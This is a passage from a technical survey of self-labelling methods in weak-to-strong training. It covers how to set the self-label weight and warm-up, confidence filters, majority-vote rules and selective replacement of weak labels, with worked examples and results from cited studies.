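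There is some theory behind the rise and fall. Liu and colleagues observed that an image classifier learned the true classes first and memorized the wrong labels later, and they prove that even a linear classifier does this. Their proof assumes that the data form two clusters in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, and that random labels replace a fixed share of the true ones.

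In the theorem, the useful early phase lasts for a number of steps at least proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate should roughly double its length. This is a reason to set the warm-up in steps instead of as a percentage of the run. If a team moves from 10,000 examples to 100,000 and keeps the warm-up at 20%, the student trains for ten times as many steps before $\alpha$ reaches its maximum, and its accuracy may already have peaked by then.

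The theorem covers random wrong labels, which are harder to learn than the true pattern. But a weak supervisor's mistakes can follow a simple pattern, such as accepting any long answer, and a student may learn that pattern as quickly as the task itself. The student may then have no early phase free of the supervisor's mistake, and changing the length of the warm-up will not create one.

### Earlier ways of setting the weight

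Gradually increasing the weight of self-labels is older than weak-to-strong training. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a network on a few labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones. The total loss was the average loss on the labelled images plus $c(t)$ times the average loss on the self-labelled ones, with

$$c(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,c_{\max} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ c_{\max} & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

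Here $t$ is the time in training, $c_{\max}$ was 3, and the weight rose from $T_1 = 100$ to $T_2 = 600$. Unlike the schedule of Burns and colleagues, this one has a period with no self-labels. Lee reasoned that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled images, while too low a weight wastes the unlabelled ones. He expected a slow rise to help the network avoid poor solutions, so that its self-labels would end up close to the true labels.

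Self-labels reduced the test error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labelled images, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. Lee calls the schedule "very important" but compares only networks with and without self-labels, so these gains do not measure the effect of raising the weight gradually.

A final coefficient of 3 gives self-labels three quarters of the total weight, the same share as an $\alpha$ of 0.75. With that $\alpha$, a student's wrong self-label outweighs a correct label on the same image, which entrenches the error. Lee's self-labels can't do this because they apply only to images that have no other label.

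Reed and colleagues combined the given label and the self-label on each example, with a constant weight. On handwritten digits, their best weights for the self-labels were 0.2 when hardened and 0.05 when soft. They argued that a learner's predictions deserve more trust as it improves. This supports raising the weight during training, which they left to future work.

Their method nevertheless included a kind of warm-up. They first trained the network on the given labels alone, then added the self-labels. They could also use the self-labels from the start, but the initial training let them give the self-labels more weight and reach a good result sooner. In current terms, $\alpha$ stayed at zero for a whole training run and then jumped to 0.2.

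The benefit varied widely between tasks. Hardened self-labels raised average precision from 30.9% to 44.6% when the task was to find people in photographs whose annotations left many people out. On detection of 200 kinds of object, the comparable score rose only from 39.8% to 40.3%. The photographs of people are an especially favorable case because the typical label error is an unlabelled person, and a network trained on many labelled people can often detect the ones the annotations missed.

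#### A separate weight for each example

A single weight gives a wrong label as much influence as a correct one. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) therefore set the weight separately for each image. After every epoch, they calculate each image's loss, which measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label. They then fit two distributions to the losses, one for images whose labels are probably correct and one, with higher losses, for images whose labels are probably wrong. The probability that an image belongs to the higher-loss group becomes its self-label weight in the next epoch.

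They compared this with a fixed weight on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 50% label noise, ordinary training peaked at 84.8% accuracy and fell to 55.9% by the end. A fixed weight of 0.2 on hardened self-labels gave the same peak and ended at 56.4%. This small difference agrees with the one-question calculation but not with Reed and colleagues' results on digits. Weights set for each image did better than fixed ones.

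The same rule would be risky in weak-to-strong training because it treats a high loss as a sign of a bad label. If a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the weak label is 0.1, the loss is 1.12 whichever of them is right. The earlier hypothetical student and supervisor are right on 80% and 70% of questions, with independent errors, so the student is right in 63% of their disagreements. In the other 37%, the rule would give a high weight to the student's error. It would also miss any supervisor mistake that the student had already learned, since the loss on it would be low.

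Arazo and colleagues also found that when most labels were wrong, the network could reduce its loss by putting every image in one class, because so many images relied on its own predictions. They added a penalty that keeps the average prediction spread across the classes. Resetting the threshold in each batch has a similar effect in the auxiliary confidence loss.

#### Early-learning regularization

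Liu and colleagues left the labels alone and added a separate term to the loss. For each example they keep a target $\mathbf{t}$, a set of class probabilities computed from the network's past outputs. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the current prediction, the loss averaged over examples is

$$L = \text{CE}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y}) + \lambda \log\big(1 - \langle \mathbf{p}, \mathbf{t} \rangle\big)$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the given label and $\langle \mathbf{p}, \mathbf{t}\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when the prediction and the target favor the same class. The second term rewards the network for staying close to what it predicted earlier. They call the method early-learning regularization, because the earlier predictions date from before the network has memorized wrong labels. A more conventional penalty on the distance between prediction and target did not work well, because the network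 overfitted the targets.

The difference from hardened self-labels is easiest to see for a yes-or-no question. If the student's past and current predictions are the same, the extra term contributes $\lambda(0.5 - f)$ to the gradient on the logit, where $f$ is the probability of "yes". The table applies this to a wrong "yes" with a weak label of 0.1 and an illustrative value of $\lambda$.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Weak label's push towards "no" | Push towards "yes" from a hardened self-label, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Push towards "yes" from early-learning regularization, $\lambda = 3$ |
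|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

The second column gives the push from the weak label at full weight, and the other two give the opposing push from each method. A hardened self-label pushes back as strongly when the student's prediction is close to a guess as when it is confident. Early-learning regularization pushes back very little when the prediction is close to a guess, and not at all when a new head predicts 0.5 for everything, so it works like a built-in warm-up for each question.

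The bottom row shows the drawback. When a student is confidently wrong, this term outweighs a correct weak label and pushes the prediction further towards 1. The term has no upper limit as long as the stored target follows the prediction, whereas the weak label limits a mixed target. The method therefore depends heavily on the student having no confident errors by the end of its early phase. Liu and colleagues showed that it prevented memorization on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, where confident early errors are probably rare. But a student with a false belief from pretraining could be confidently wrong from the start.

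### Which settings researchers have tested

Several of the weights in use were a default, a precaution or a value carried over from other models.

| Source | Self-label weight | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | delayed, then rising | argued for, without a constant weight for comparison |
| Reed and colleagues | constant 0.2, after training on labels alone | worked best on digits |
| Arazo and colleagues | reset for each image every epoch | did better than constant weights |
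| Burns and colleagues, paper | rising to 0.5 or 0.75 over 20% of the run | tuned on smaller models and 8 of 22 datasets |
| Burns and colleagues, code | near zero for 10% of the run, then 0.5 | default setting |
| EleutherAI | 0.5, with no warm-up mentioned | taken from the original loss |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.2 | precaution for small batches |
| Xu and colleagues | six combinations of maximum and warm-up | best result reported |

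Burns and colleagues did not use the full GPT-4 model in their tuning, so the weight of 0.75 for their largest students was presumably at least partly an extrapolation. The large gain in PGR shows that the setting worked for those models, but not that a weight of 0.5 or a warm-up of 10% or 40% would have done worse.

According to the released code's notes, results are qualitatively similar to the paper's when the gap in model size is large and the user averages several runs, even though $\alpha$ follows a very different path. EleutherAI's students also did slightly better with the loss than without it on most datasets, apparently with no warm-up. Perhaps the shape of the warm-up matters little as long as the student learns the task quickly. But these comparisons also differ in models, datasets and training methods, and none has a separate count of the student's own errors.

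A proper test would keep the maximum weight fixed and vary only when self-labels take over, then do the reverse. Reporting results for every setting would be more useful than reporting only the best, since a method that works at one setting out of six is much harder to use than one that works at all six.

### Choosing the settings with a labelled sample

A few hundred reliably labelled questions are enough for a rough choice of weight and warm-up, provided they stay out of training. The team first trains the student on weak labels alone, saving a copy every few percent of the run, then scores each copy on the labelled questions to produce a version of the earlier table of own and shared errors. The best time for self-labels to take over is near the peak in student accuracy. If no saved copy is clearly more accurate than the supervisor, there is no reason under the net-gain rule to use self-labels.

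Suppose the peak comes after a fraction $h$ of the run. For $\alpha$ to pass 0.5 at that point, a linear warm-up must last

$$W = 2\,h\,\alpha_{\max}$$

as a fraction of the run. With a peak at 20%, the warm-up should be 20% for a maximum of 0.5 and 30% for a maximum of 0.75. If the maximum is below 0.5, the warm-up can simply end at the peak.

The labelled questions can also narrow down the maximum. In the one-question calculation, a student with a given $\alpha$ keeps its answer only if the supervisor's confidence in the opposite answer is below $0.5/(1-\alpha)$. $\alpha$ therefore sets how confident the supervisor must be to overrule the student. In an invented example, the two models disagree on 120 of 400 labelled questions.

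| Supervisor's confidence | Disagreements | Student right | Supervisor right | $\alpha$ at which the student keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 60–70% | 32 | 22 | 10 | 0.286 |
| 70–80% | 24 | 14 | 10 | 0.375 |
| 80–90% | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0.444 |
| 90–100% | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.375, the student keeps its own answers in the first three rows, where it is right 66 times, and adopts the supervisor's in the last two, where the supervisor is right 15 times, for a total of 81 correct answers. At 0.5, the student keeps all its answers and gets 75 right, and with no self-labels it gets the supervisor's 45. Self-labels clearly help in this sample, but we can't tell from it whether 0.375 is better than 0.5. The difference comes from 24 questions, on which the supervisor is right 15 times and the student 9. If the supervisor and student were equally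 good on these questions, a split at least this favorable to the supervisor would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

There is a simple rule behind this pattern. If the supervisor is well calibrated and the two models' errors are independent, the student's answer is the better bet whenever its accuracy $s$ is higher than the supervisor's stated confidence. The corresponding weight is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{2s}$$

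which is 0.286 for a student that is right 70% of the time, 0.375 for 80% and 0.444 for 90%. It reaches 0.5 only for a student that is always right. The values that Burns and colleagues used are higher, and they worked well for the largest students. The rule is probably too cautious there because it ignores similar questions, which can push an answer that settles close to the threshold back over it. It is best used to choose a low setting to include in the trials.

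The last step is to test a few settings in actual training. The team can continue training from a checkpoint of the student saved at the peak, using maximum self-label weights of, say, 0, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75. Starting every run from the same checkpoint saves computing time and keeps the takeover point fixed. The team must save the optimizer state and the position in the learning-rate schedule along with the model's weights. Once it has picked a maximum, it can repeat the comparison from an earlier and a later checkpoint.

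The runs should be compared question by question. If, out of 400 labelled questions, only the first setting is right on 18 and only the second is right on 8, the first is ahead by 2.5 points. Two equally good settings would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. When the difference is this uncertain, the lower $\alpha$ is the better choice, because confident weak labels can then still correct the student. Some labelled questions should be kept back for a final check, since the best of several settings will look slightly better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

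Agreement with held-out weak labels is a poor substitute for accuracy when comparing values of $\alpha$. In the example above, the student trained with $\alpha = 0$ agrees most with the supervisor but answers 36 fewer questions correctly than the student trained with $\alpha = 0.375$. Burns and colleagues and EleutherAI both used weak labels to decide when to stop training. With the confidence loss, that rule can favor a checkpoint saved before the self-labels had much effect.

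### Choosing without labels

If the target task has no reliable labels, developers can tune the settings on a similar task that does. Burns and colleagues similarly tuned on eight datasets and applied the settings to the other fourteen, and the loss improved results on most of the 22. But the tasks need to be close. EleutherAI notes that the loss helped on language tasks but not on chess, and argues that developers will need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm that a model has generalized as intended.

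The related task can also supply a rough estimate of the student's accuracy for the formula above. If no such estimate is available, a maximum weight of about 0.3 is a cautious choice, because weak labels with more than 71% confidence can still outweigh the student's own prediction. The supervisor's confident mistakes can outweigh it too, so a student that is far better than its supervisor will gain less than it could.

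To set the warm-up, the team can count how many answers change from one checkpoint to the next during training on weak labels. While many answers are still changing, the head is still learning the task and its predictions make poor targets. The team can also train a second student on the same data in a different order and count the answers on which the two students differ, since those depend partly on chance. Raising $\alpha$ once both counts level off avoids reinforcing the most arbitrary early errors. It does not protect against mistakes that both students learned from the same supervisor or brought with them from pretraining, since those answers are stable too.

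## Choosing which self-labels to train on, and how often

The self-label weight is the same for every question. Developers can also choose which self-labels the student trains on, how many times it trains on each one, and whether the labels are soft or hard. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from self-training without a weak supervisor, where there are no other labels to counteract the model's mistakes.

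### Blended examples and more labelled ones

Arazo and colleagues, whose study made the term "confirmation bias" common in machine learning, added safeguards to a plain form of self-training. They trained an image classifier on a small labelled set for 10 epochs, then on all the images for several hundred more. The network's predictions in one epoch became the targets for the unlabelled images in the next. They kept these self-labels soft because they found that soft labels worked better than hard ones, though they give no figures for the difference. Training on a soft self-label that equals the current prediction doesn't change the network, so they added one loss term that favors confident predictions and another that discourages putting every image in the same class.

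The first safeguard was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

The share $\delta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the network has labelled a dog as a cat, and mixup blends this image with one of a truck at $\delta = 0.6$. The target is then 60% "cat" and 40% "truck". The wrong label rarely gets full weight, and the image is blended with a different one each time, so the network finds it harder to memorize the wrong label. Training on blends also lowers the network's confidence on ordinary images, so its next self-labels are less extreme.

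The second safeguard was a minimum number of correctly labelled images in each batch. Without it, when 500 images were labelled, a batch of 100 contained one of them on average, and self-labels supplied about 99% of the training signal. Reserving 16 places in each batch for labelled images lowered that share to 84%. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

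| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 500 labels, plain self-training was probably worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained only on the labelled ones had an error of 43.6%, although that run also used extra image distortions and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With 4,000 labels, an average batch already contained about nine labelled images, so reserving 16 places for them made less difference.

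With mixup, reserving 64 places per batch for labelled images instead of 16 raised the error from 13.7% to 19.4% with 500 labels, and from 38.8% to 46.3% on CIFAR-100. The network probably overfitted the labelled images, which it saw very often, and learned less from the unlabelled ones.

Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's confidence in its wrong predictions rose sharply during plain self-training, and that both safeguards reduced it. Even with both safeguards, a different architecture had an error of 29.5% with 500 labels, because it fitted wrong self-labels without properly learning the labelled images. Light dropout lowered this error to 14.1%, but heavier dropout gave 30.6%.

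These safeguards may not carry over to weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues tried stronger dropout and an extra loss that rewarded the student for giving the same answer to a rephrased question, but neither clearly helped. Their students also had no correctly labelled examples to reserve places for.

### Training on sampled answers

A language model that writes out its answers can produce self-labels by sampling. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on those answers. They ran this loop for five rounds, with each newly trained model answering the same questions again. The standard version used no weak labels or correct answers.

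In principle, this kind of training need not make a model more confident. If the model samples an answer $y$ with its own probability $p_\theta(y)$, the average gradient from training on that answer is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

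Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and trains on its own sampled answers. It samples "yes" 70% of the time, which pushes the logit for "yes" up by 0.3, and "no" 30% of the time, which pushes it down by 0.7, so the two effects cancel on average. A hardened self-label would be "yes" every time, so training would always push the logit up.

The standard loop broke the conditions for this result in two ways. One was truncated sampling. At each step, the model drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 0.96, exact sampling occasionally picks a different token. Training on that pick lowers the likely token's probability by a large amount, which balances the frequent small increases. Truncated sampling always picks the likely token, so only the increases remain. This applied to 73% of steps at the start and, because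 the model had become more confident, 90% after five rounds.

The other was training on each answer twice. The calculation assumes a fresh sample from the current model, but by the second pass the model has already moved toward the stored answer. In an extreme case, the model with 70% on "yes" samples one answer and trains on it until it gives no other. If this were repeated many times, about 70% of runs would end with a model certain of "yes" and 30% with a model certain of "no", which the original model had considered unlikely. The average prediction across runs would still be 70% "yes".

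Sumit and colleagues tested both explanations by measuring the entropy of the model's own answers. In the standard loop, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Exact sampling raised this to 85.6%, and a single pass raised it to 94.4%. Training twice on half the answers, which takes the same number of steps as a single pass, gave 88.1%, so the benefit of the single pass did not come only from taking fewer steps. With both changes, entropy stayed level, as the theory predicts, though they ran this version with only one random seed.

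The auxiliary confidence loss is further from exact sampling than the standard loop, because hardening always selects the likelier answer. Sampling the self-label instead would remove this push toward confidence, but a sampled label would act on average like a soft self-label, which doesn't protect the student's correct answers from a contrary weak label.

### Accuracy and confidence after five rounds

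On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567. Accuracy fell more in the fifth of answers the model was most confident about, from 0.867 to 0.800, which raised the number of wrong answers from about 16 of 120 to about 24.

One would expect this result if self-training had strengthened some of the model's errors. But the most confident fifth can contain different questions before and after training, and the comparison does not follow individual errors, so it is not direct evidence that training strengthened them.

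The table shows the effects of several changes to the loop, averaged over three seeds. To measure calibration drift, Sumit and colleagues first rescaled the starting model's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy, then applied the same scaling after round five. Drift is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

| Training method | Calibration drift | Accuracy in the most confident fifth |
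|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.800 |
| Half the answers, two passes | −0.003 | 0.817 |
| All the answers, one pass | −0.017 | 0.844 |
| Skipping tokens already above 90% | −0.019 | 0.831 |
| Bonus for entropy | 0.000 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.883 |
| 50% reference answers | −0.190 | 0.881 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. Using two samples per question keeps the model from committing to one answer, because the samples can disagree. Both improved the model's ability to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but also left it underconfident. The other changes did not clearly improve this ability.

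Replacing half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers restored accuracy among its most confident answers, but overall accuracy was only 0.569. The training and test questions differed, so learning the right answer to a trivia question would not necessarily correct a mistake on the test. This version also caused the largest drift. It would have looked like a clear success on an ordinary measure of calibration, because the starting model was so overconfident that lowering its confidence by any method improved the score.

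Most of the drift is easy to undo afterwards. Sumit and colleagues rescaled the logits until the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. With focal loss, this reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 they got with correct labels. But rescaling does not change which answer a model ranks highest, so it can lower the model's confidence in an entrenched error but cannot correct it.

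Training only on the more confident half of the model's answers produced drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half of the same size, and entropy fell faster. This test used one seed and was treated as a warning, not an established result. The direction of the effect is plausible because the model's most confident answers conflict least with its existing predictions.

All comparisons of training methods used the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. Most effects were small, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiments show how repetition and truncation can sharpen a model's confidence, but not which settings to use for a much larger student that also trains on weak labels.

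### What a confidence filter removes

Confidence filters have worked well in image classification. *FixMatch*, by Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, trains on a self-label only if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.95. Few predictions are that confident early in training, so the filter delays the use of self-labels much as a warm-up does. A low threshold reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 1.5 percentage points, even though it let in more data.

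But the threshold was not enough by itself. Sohn and colleagues predict the self-label from a slightly altered image, then train the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted version. When they used slight alterations for both versions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. Heavy distortions show whether the network gives the same answer despite changes that shouldn't matter, which its confidence on a single image does not show.

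A confidence filter removes the student's low-confidence errors and keeps its high-confidence ones. In the earlier invented sample, a 90% cut-off would keep all 24 of the student's confident mistakes, including the 22 on questions with a negation. It would remove the less confident mistakes on other questions, which might have been easier to correct, so the remaining errors would be more alike than the original ones.

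In weak-to-strong training, a cut-off on the student's confidence can also make the student lose correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the student gives it a probability of 0.95, the weak label is 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The student's prediction passes a 90% cut-off, so its self-label of 1 is mixed with the weak label to give a target of 0.55. Training lowers the prediction toward this target, but once it falls below 0.9, the cut-off excludes the self-label and only the weak label remains. If no other examples affect the prediction, it ends at 0.1.

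For a cut-off $c$, the student keeps its "yes" only if the mixed target stays above the cut-off:

$$(1-\alpha)w+\alpha > c$$

With a weak label of 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.9, $\alpha$ must be above 0.89. A strict filter reapplied at every training step can therefore remove most of the student's protection from supervisor errors. Selecting the questions once, from a saved checkpoint, avoids this problem but keeps any mistakes in the selection.

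#### Confidence terms without hard labels

Burns and colleagues tried two other ways of rewarding confidence. One added $-(f-0.5)^2$ to the loss, a term that falls as the prediction $f$ moves away from 0.5, and the other penalized entropy. Both terms behave a little like a gradual filter because they barely push the student when its prediction is near 0.5. At a prediction of 0.51, the squared term pushes the logit by 0.005 and the entropy penalty pushes it by 0.010, before any weighting, while a hardened self-label pushes it by 0.49.

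Both terms helped in preliminary experiments with linear classifiers on a model's activations. In full fine-tuning, they generally did worse than the hardened loss, and they did poorly when the classes were unbalanced or the team did not balance the self-labels. This suggests that the extra influence hardening gives to uncertain self-labels was useful on those tasks, perhaps because the student's uncertain predictions were still more accurate than the supervisor's labels. That influence would be harmful on a task where the student was only guessing.

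### Filtering the supervisor's labels

Another option is to filter the weak labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The supervisor's confidence was well calibrated, so a failure to pick out good labels probably doesn't explain why filtering stopped helping.

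The more likely problem is that the remaining questions are too easy. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on the full set of test puzzles, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. Even a filter that removed every wrong label could therefore leave the student without the examples it needed most. If the supervisor is confident mainly on questions the student can already answer, the remaining labels will correct few of the student's errors.

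Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trained filter uses the supervisor's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. For the 13-billion-parameter student mentioned earlier, training on the labels the supervisor was most confident about gave 75.1% accuracy, barely above the 74.7% for randomly chosen labels. Training on the labels the filter selected gave 80.9%, close to the 81.2% for correct labels.

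On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels kept by the selection method were correct. The method learned from a different set of labelled questions in the same multiple-choice format, so it did not need correct labels for the target task. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. It also favors easy examples. This may help the student learn, but it makes the chess result an important caution for tasks where the hard questions matter most.

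### Retraining on confident examples

Training can use the student's confidence to select examples without using its answers as labels. In their study of misleading features, Liu and colleagues retrained students on the examples the students were most confident about, but kept the supervisor's labels as targets.

They also replaced ordinary cross-entropy with a generalized form. If the student gives the weak label a probability $p$, the loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $q$ is between 0 and 1, and its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$. If $q$ is 0.7, for example, a weak label to which the student gives 5% produces only about 12% of its usual gradient. The student can therefore keep a confident answer when the supervisor disagrees, but this loss doesn't reinforce that answer the way training on a self-label would.

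The experiments used image datasets in which a feature such as the background usually matched the correct label. The share of images that broke this pattern differed between the supervisor's training data and the student's. Retraining improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The table gives the average relative gains over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
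|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | not defined |

Using all the examples in the second stage instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Selecting confident examples helped partly for a reason specific to this problem. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data were balanced, the confident subset contained fewer images that broke the usual pattern. This made the subset more like the supervisor's training data, which should help according to the theory.

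Accuracy in the worst group still rose, so dropping those images did not harm that group in these experiments. The result could easily differ if a filter removed rare cases that the supervisor had labeled correctly. The experiments also provide little evidence about confident self-labels, because the retraining used none.

### Predicting what the student knows

Lang and colleagues let the student replace the weak label with its own only when a classifier predicts that the student will answer correctly. The classifier is a second output on the student's network. To train it, they had the student answer school science questions from ARC, a dataset with known answers, marked each response right or wrong, and trained the classifier to predict these marks. Such a classifier can learn that some kinds of confident answer are usually wrong, provided the labelled questions include those kinds.

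When the predicted chance of a correct answer is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a slightly smoothed weak label:

$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{average label of similar questions}$$

The similar questions come from the same batch, and some of their labels may be the student's own. This smoothing can change which answer a weak label favors only if the supervisor is nearly undecided. For example, a label of 0.4 can rise to at most 0.46, which is still below 0.5.

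The table gives the student's PGR with two different supervisors.

| Supervisor and task | Ordinary training | Auxiliary confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

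The selective method did best on all six, and on BoolQ it avoided the drop in accuracy that the confidence loss caused with the weaker supervisor. But the selection does not explain the whole gain. In one comparison with the Qwen supervisor, Lang and colleagues trained the extra output on ARC but used ordinary weak labels for every question. This alone raised PGR to 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. The student apparently benefited from training on the labelled science questions even when its predictions about its own knowledge were not used.

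The classifier also has to work on the new task. After training on ARC, its ROC AUC was 89% on SciQ and 80% on CosmosQA, but 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. Training the classifier on GSM8K itself raised this only to 69%. Even a high ROC AUC would not rule out a cluster of confident errors, because it averages over the whole task.

Each wrong acceptance is also more serious than under the confidence loss, because a self-label that the classifier accepts completely replaces the weak label in the target. If the student wrongly prefers "yes" and the classifier accepts that label, the target is 1 even when the supervisor is almost certain of "no".

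### Rejecting weak majorities

With majority-vote self-labels, the winning answer may have only a small share of the samples. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show why a common reinforcement learning method reacts strongly to such votes. The method, GRPO, compares each sample's reward with the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the samples match the winning answer and receive a reward of 1, each of them counts with weight

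$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each sample that gave the winning answer has a weight of 0.5 when that answer has 80% of the samples, and 3 when it has 10%. Multiplying each weight by the answer's share gives a total of 0.4 per sample drawn for the clear vote and 0.3 for the very uncertain one, so the uncertain vote still has three-quarters as much influence.

Yan and colleagues reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next most common by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer had 40% and the correct one 35%, this rule would reject the vote. It would still accept a wrong answer that had 60% when the correct one had 20%.

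The paper also introduces negative labels, which lower the reward for answers that are probably wrong. An answer receives one if fewer than 12.5% of the samples give it and the model was more uncertain than average while writing it. The second condition is meant to spare rare correct answers. On a set of competition problems, these labels were right nearly every time, but most rare answers to such problems are wrong anyway.

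With 32 samples per question, accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems rose from 2.6% with ordinary majority voting to 8.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 16.8% to 26.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The contest has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain amounts to fewer than two problems. The smaller model's accuracy was 1.2% without negative labels and 3.9% without the stricter voting rule. Rejecting weak majorities apparently left it too little to learn from unless it also had negative labels.

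On Minerva, a set of science problems, the rule scored 29.5%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary voting with the same model. Correct answers can differ in form or rounding, which splits the vote, and the rule rejected too many majorities.

Neither part of the method adds much to a yes-or-no task. The more common answer always has at least half of the samples, so the voting rule only requires its share to exceed 56.25%. A negative label for "yes" is the same as a positive label for "no". In weak-to-strong training with two classes, the method therefore amounts to a low confidence threshold.

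### Making the choices for a run

The first choice is between soft and hard self-labels. Soft labels suit a run in which the weak label should be able to correct any isolated answer. Hard labels are worth trying if the student is clearly more accurate than its supervisor on the labelled sample. For written answers with no weak label, exact sampling adds less confidence than always choosing the most likely answer.

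To decide whether to filter self-labels by confidence, the team can sort the labelled questions by the proposed confidence score and compare the student's accuracy with the supervisor's on those above the cut-off. Suppose a filter accepts 150 of 400 questions, and the student is right on 138 of them and the supervisor on 120. Using the student's answers gives 18 more correct labels, but if all 12 of its mistakes concern the same topic, the team should keep the weak labels for that topic. The student can train on the weak label alone for questions the filter rejects, so that the harder questions stay in training.

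A single pass over the data is the safer default when there are enough questions. The confidence loss recomputes its self-labels on a second pass, whereas Sumit and colleagues' loop repeats the old answers exactly. But the student's new answer is still far from independent of its previous self-label, because it partly reflects what the student learned from that label. To test whether repetition itself does harm, the team can compare one pass over all the questions with two passes over a random half, which takes the same number of steps. If there are too few questions for one pass to be enough, the team should at least regenerate written self-labels before each new pass.

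The last choice is how many correctly labelled examples to include in each batch. Arazo and colleagues got their best results with 8 to 16 in a batch of 100, or roughly three to five in a batch of 32. With 300 labelled questions, 10,000 weakly labelled ones and five places per batch reserved for the labelled questions, each labelled question would appear about six times per pass through the weakly labelled ones. The student could start to memorize the labelled questions, so the team needs a separate labelled set to check the result.

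Which questions to label probably matters as much as how many. In Sumit and colleagues' reference-data runs, half of the training answers came from the dataset, yet accuracy on other questions hardly changed. If the student's confident mistakes involve negation, a few dozen labelled questions with negations are likely to correct more of those mistakes than several hundred without negations.

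## Adding correction that does not come from the student

Labelled questions with negations can correct a student that misreads negation, because the labels do not depend on the student. Confidence filters and majority votes do depend on it. The student's probability, its agreement across samples and its answers to related questions stay the same whatever the correct answer is, so no rule based only on them can reliably distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

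Correction can be more or less independent of the student. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Suppose a student and a checker each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly.

| | Independent errors | Checker shares three quarters of the student's errors |
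|---|---|---|
| Student's errors that the checker rejects | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Student's correct answers that the checker rejects | 16 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

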